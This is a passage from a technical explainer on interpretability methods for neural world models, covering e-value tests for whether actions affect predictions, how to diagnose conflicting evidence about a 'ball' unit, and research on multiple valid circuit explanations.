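Researchers can also calibrate on a real model if they can create one situation where an effect is certainly absent and another where it is certainly present. Xu and colleagues did this for the effect of actions in four published types of dynamics model. The same design can be applied to units, which they did not study.

The DIAMOND experiments used Boxing, Pong and Breakout. In the active condition, the game executed the recorded action. In the null condition, it executed a separate random action, so the recorded one had no effect. Each test compared how well the model predicted the real next frame from the recorded action and from randomly drawn alternatives. The result was an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if actions have no effect, so it reaches 20 by chance at most 5% of the time. Any value of 20 or above counted as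 a detection.

The obvious score adds up the log-probabilities of all 12,288 colour values in a frame. It raised no false alarms in the null condition, but it also detected nothing in the 96 segments of play in the active condition, where the actions visibly moved the player, paddle or ball. A small error shared by all the values becomes large when they are added up. If the recorded action scores 0.01 worse per value than the alternatives, the total is 123 worse, enough to hide a real effect. The researchers therefore shrank the total by a small factor. The best factor isn't known in advance, so they averaged the e-values from fifteen factors. This average detected the effect in all 96 segments and still raised no false alarms.

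| Model | What the columns count | Plain total | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Segments with a detection, out of 96 | 0 | 96 |
| IRIS | Games with a detection in at least 24 of 32 segments, out of 26 | 10 | 24 |
| TD-MPC2 | Tasks with a detection in at least 24 of 32 segments, out of 6 | 1 | 6 |
| iVideoGPT | Robot videos with a detection, out of 159 | 143 | 155 |

The last three rows use a version of the mixture that gives extra weight to the factor that did best on validation data. Xu and colleagues counted 14 false alarms in 26,664 tests under the null, across all the scores they tried on these models.

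They also weakened the effect by having the simulator execute the recorded action only part of the time. The mixture reached 24 detections out of 32 in seven of nine games and tasks when the simulator executed half of the recorded actions, in four when it executed a fifth, and in none when it executed a twentieth. Failing to detect an effect when only a twentieth are executed therefore doesn't show whether actions matter.

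One of their controls failed for this reason. In the simulated world where actions had no effect, they deliberately ran an invalid version of the test that should have raised many false alarms. It raised none, because the score they used could not detect anything. When they repeated the control with a more sensitive score, the invalid test raised false alarms in 98% to 100% of episodes. They planned this repeat only after seeing the first result, but it still shows that a control without false alarms is reassuring only if its score is sensitive enough to produce them.

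For unit 37, a null check would patch the unit from a donor with the ball in the same place, which should not move the predicted ball. A power check would patch the whole layer from a donor with the ball elsewhere, which should move the predicted ball. The researcher can then reduce the shift until it is too small to measure. If ten units contribute equally to a shift of 16 rows, each contributes 1.6 rows, which a ball detector accurate only to within two rows would miss.

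### Three sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are measurement errors, which shrink with more episodes, better masks or a more sensitive test. Others arise because the methods answer different questions, in which case both results are correct and more data will not reconcile them. In the remaining cases, one result contradicts the claim, and the claim is false. It is best to rule out measurement error first, because that usually takes only more runs of existing tests.

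Joshi and colleagues distinguish different questions by placing each claim on Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung covers associations, such as whether a unit is active when the ball is present. The second covers the average effects of interventions, and the third covers what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Dissection and probing are on the first rung, and ablation and patching are on the second. A high IoU with no ablation effect is therefore a contradiction only if the label was supposed to mean that the model uses the unit.

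Two interventions on the same neurons can also test different things. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found this in a small language model that had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions, so by the usual standards the selected neurons looked important for answering questions about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons being at their normal level, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital. A "ball" unit in the dynamics model could behave the same way.

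The next table lists the likely causes of each observed pattern, reversing the earlier table of hypotheses, which lists the results each explanation predicts.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Type | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods rank units differently, and each also disagrees with itself across halves of the data | Noisy scores | Measurement error | Add episodes and correct the correlation for noise |
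| High IoU, but a linear probe on the unit alone fails | Weak activity elsewhere on the map, or a nonlinear code | Measurement error or different questions | Plot activation against ball position, then try a small MLP |
| High IoU, but ablating the unit does nothing | Redundant or unused unit | Different questions | Ablate growing groups, and switch the unit on in an empty spot |
| Zero ablation has an effect, but resampling does not | Later layers need the unit's usual level | Different questions | Patch from a donor with the ball elsewhere |
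| High attribution, but ablation does nothing | Attribution follows the bright parts of the input, or other units compensate | Measurement error or different questions | Randomise the weights, then ablate groups |
| Ablation has an effect, but attribution is near zero | The output is flat for small changes | Different questions | Use integrated gradients from recipient to donor |
| Ablation harms the ball and the paddles equally | General damage, or a unit that responds to every object | Measurement error or false claim | Use smaller edits and matched random groups |
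| All methods agree until the paddle stops following the ball | Paddle unit | False claim | Test the label "paddle" on new episodes |

If a label fails its test, as "ball" does in the last row, any replacement chosen to fit the results, such as "small bright shape", also needs to be tested on fresh episodes.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a researcher has run the full set of tests on unit 37 and obtained these invented results.

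| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for "ball" | 0.38 | 0.002 with shuffled masks |
| $R^2$ for the ball's row, whole layer | 0.95 | 0.94 without unit 37 |
| Frames that lose the ball when unit 37 is ablated | 5% | 4% for single random units |
| Frames that lose the ball when the ten units with the highest IoU are ablated | 71% | 9% for matched random groups of ten |
| The same test on the ten units minus unit 37 | 55% | 71% with unit 37 |
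| Share of unit 37's pixel attribution that falls on the ball | 48% | 45% after randomising the weights |

Dissection seems to support the label and ablation seems to contradict it. The researcher first considers measurement error. If the test used 1,000 frames, the 5% figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for independent frames, and more if they come from a few episodes. The difference between 5% and 4% could easily be noise. The test has enough power to detect a lost ball, since it did so in 71% of frames when the group was ablated. Ablating unit 37 alone therefore has little or no effect.

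The unit could be unused, or other units could make up for its loss. The probes favour the second explanation but don't prove it. Removing unit 37 lowers $R^2$ by only 0.01, so the other 63 units carry nearly all of its information about the ball. (That drop does raise the squared error by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.06 of the variance, so it is worth comparing with the drop for other units.)

The group ablations are more decisive. Ablating all ten units removes the ball in 71% of frames, far more than ablating ten random units with a similar total change, so later layers do use the group. This would also be true if unit 37 contributed nothing and later layers used only the other nine. Ablating only those nine removes the ball in 55% of frames. Ablating unit 37 therefore adds 16 percentage points when the other nine are also ablated but only about one when they are intact, as expected of a redundant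 unit. Ten units have only 1,024 subsets, so the researcher could ablate each subset to find out which units can replace which.

The attribution result adds almost nothing for or against the label. Attribution places 48% of the score on a ball that fills 0.4% of the frame, but it places 45% there even with random weights, so nearly all of the 48% comes from the method and the mostly black image.

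Unit 37 therefore belongs to a redundant group of about ten units, which the model uses to draw the ball. "Ball detector" is a reasonable description of what activates the unit, but a claim about what the model depends on should refer to the group. The whole group might instead respond to any small bright shape, and testing frames with a second small object would settle that. The researcher has also measured the effect only on the next frame, so the effect on the rest of the rollout is unknown.

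### When several explanations fit the same network

The diagnosis assumes there is one correct account of how the model draws the ball. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation, then counted how many passed the field's usual tests.

Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. The neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted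 perfectly, in 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

By this argument, one researcher might find five units that draw the ball in Pong, another might find a different five, and both accounts might pass every test.

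The common reply that nobody needs a unique explanation only partly answers Méloux and colleagues, though they take it seriously. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different divisions. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the purpose and the standard of simplicity, so the surviving explanations did compete. The reply works better for modest claims. If ablating other groups of units has the same effect, it is still true that "ablating these ten units removes the ball in 71% of frames", but not that "these ten units are the model's ball mechanism".

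Most of the evidence from larger networks contradicts another reply, that tiny networks are unusual. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with identical functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that such duplicates must exist, because a large network has so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly the same output. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the circuits it found and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable, so circuits that pass the same test may still do different things.

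Yavuz provides the most direct evidence about groups of neurons. In a second experiment, three language models answered two-step riddles, such as one with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. The full group switched the preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data.

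Someone checking a unit label can use better experiments to eliminate some of the competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Units A and B both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all reproduce the output on every input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the first two are equally simple. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts "B does it". Doing the same to B rules out "A does it". If A and B are ball units, the researcher would switch each one on over an empty part of the court. This can reveal a redundant unit's influence when switching the unit off can't, as long as later layers don't suppress the extra ball.

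Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with a list of explanations that fit the data, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and removes those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention up to a chosen cost can separate the remaining explanations. More than one may remain, but if the true explanation was on the original list, they all correctly predict the result of every intervention within that limit. They tested the procedure on networks that might be using either the shape of a digit or the colour of its ink, two possibilities that ordinary test images could not distinguish. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image.

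The guarantee fails if the true explanation was never on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues examined networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation relied on. The procedure could still finish normally and issue a guarantee about interventions on that unit, but 20 extra random interventions refuted 69% of these guarantees. The shortcut connections in DIAMOND's U-Net make a similar mistake possible. If, in every explanation on the list, the ball's position passes through the bottleneck, the researcher should add one in which it goes around, and reserve some random interventions to test the selected explanation.
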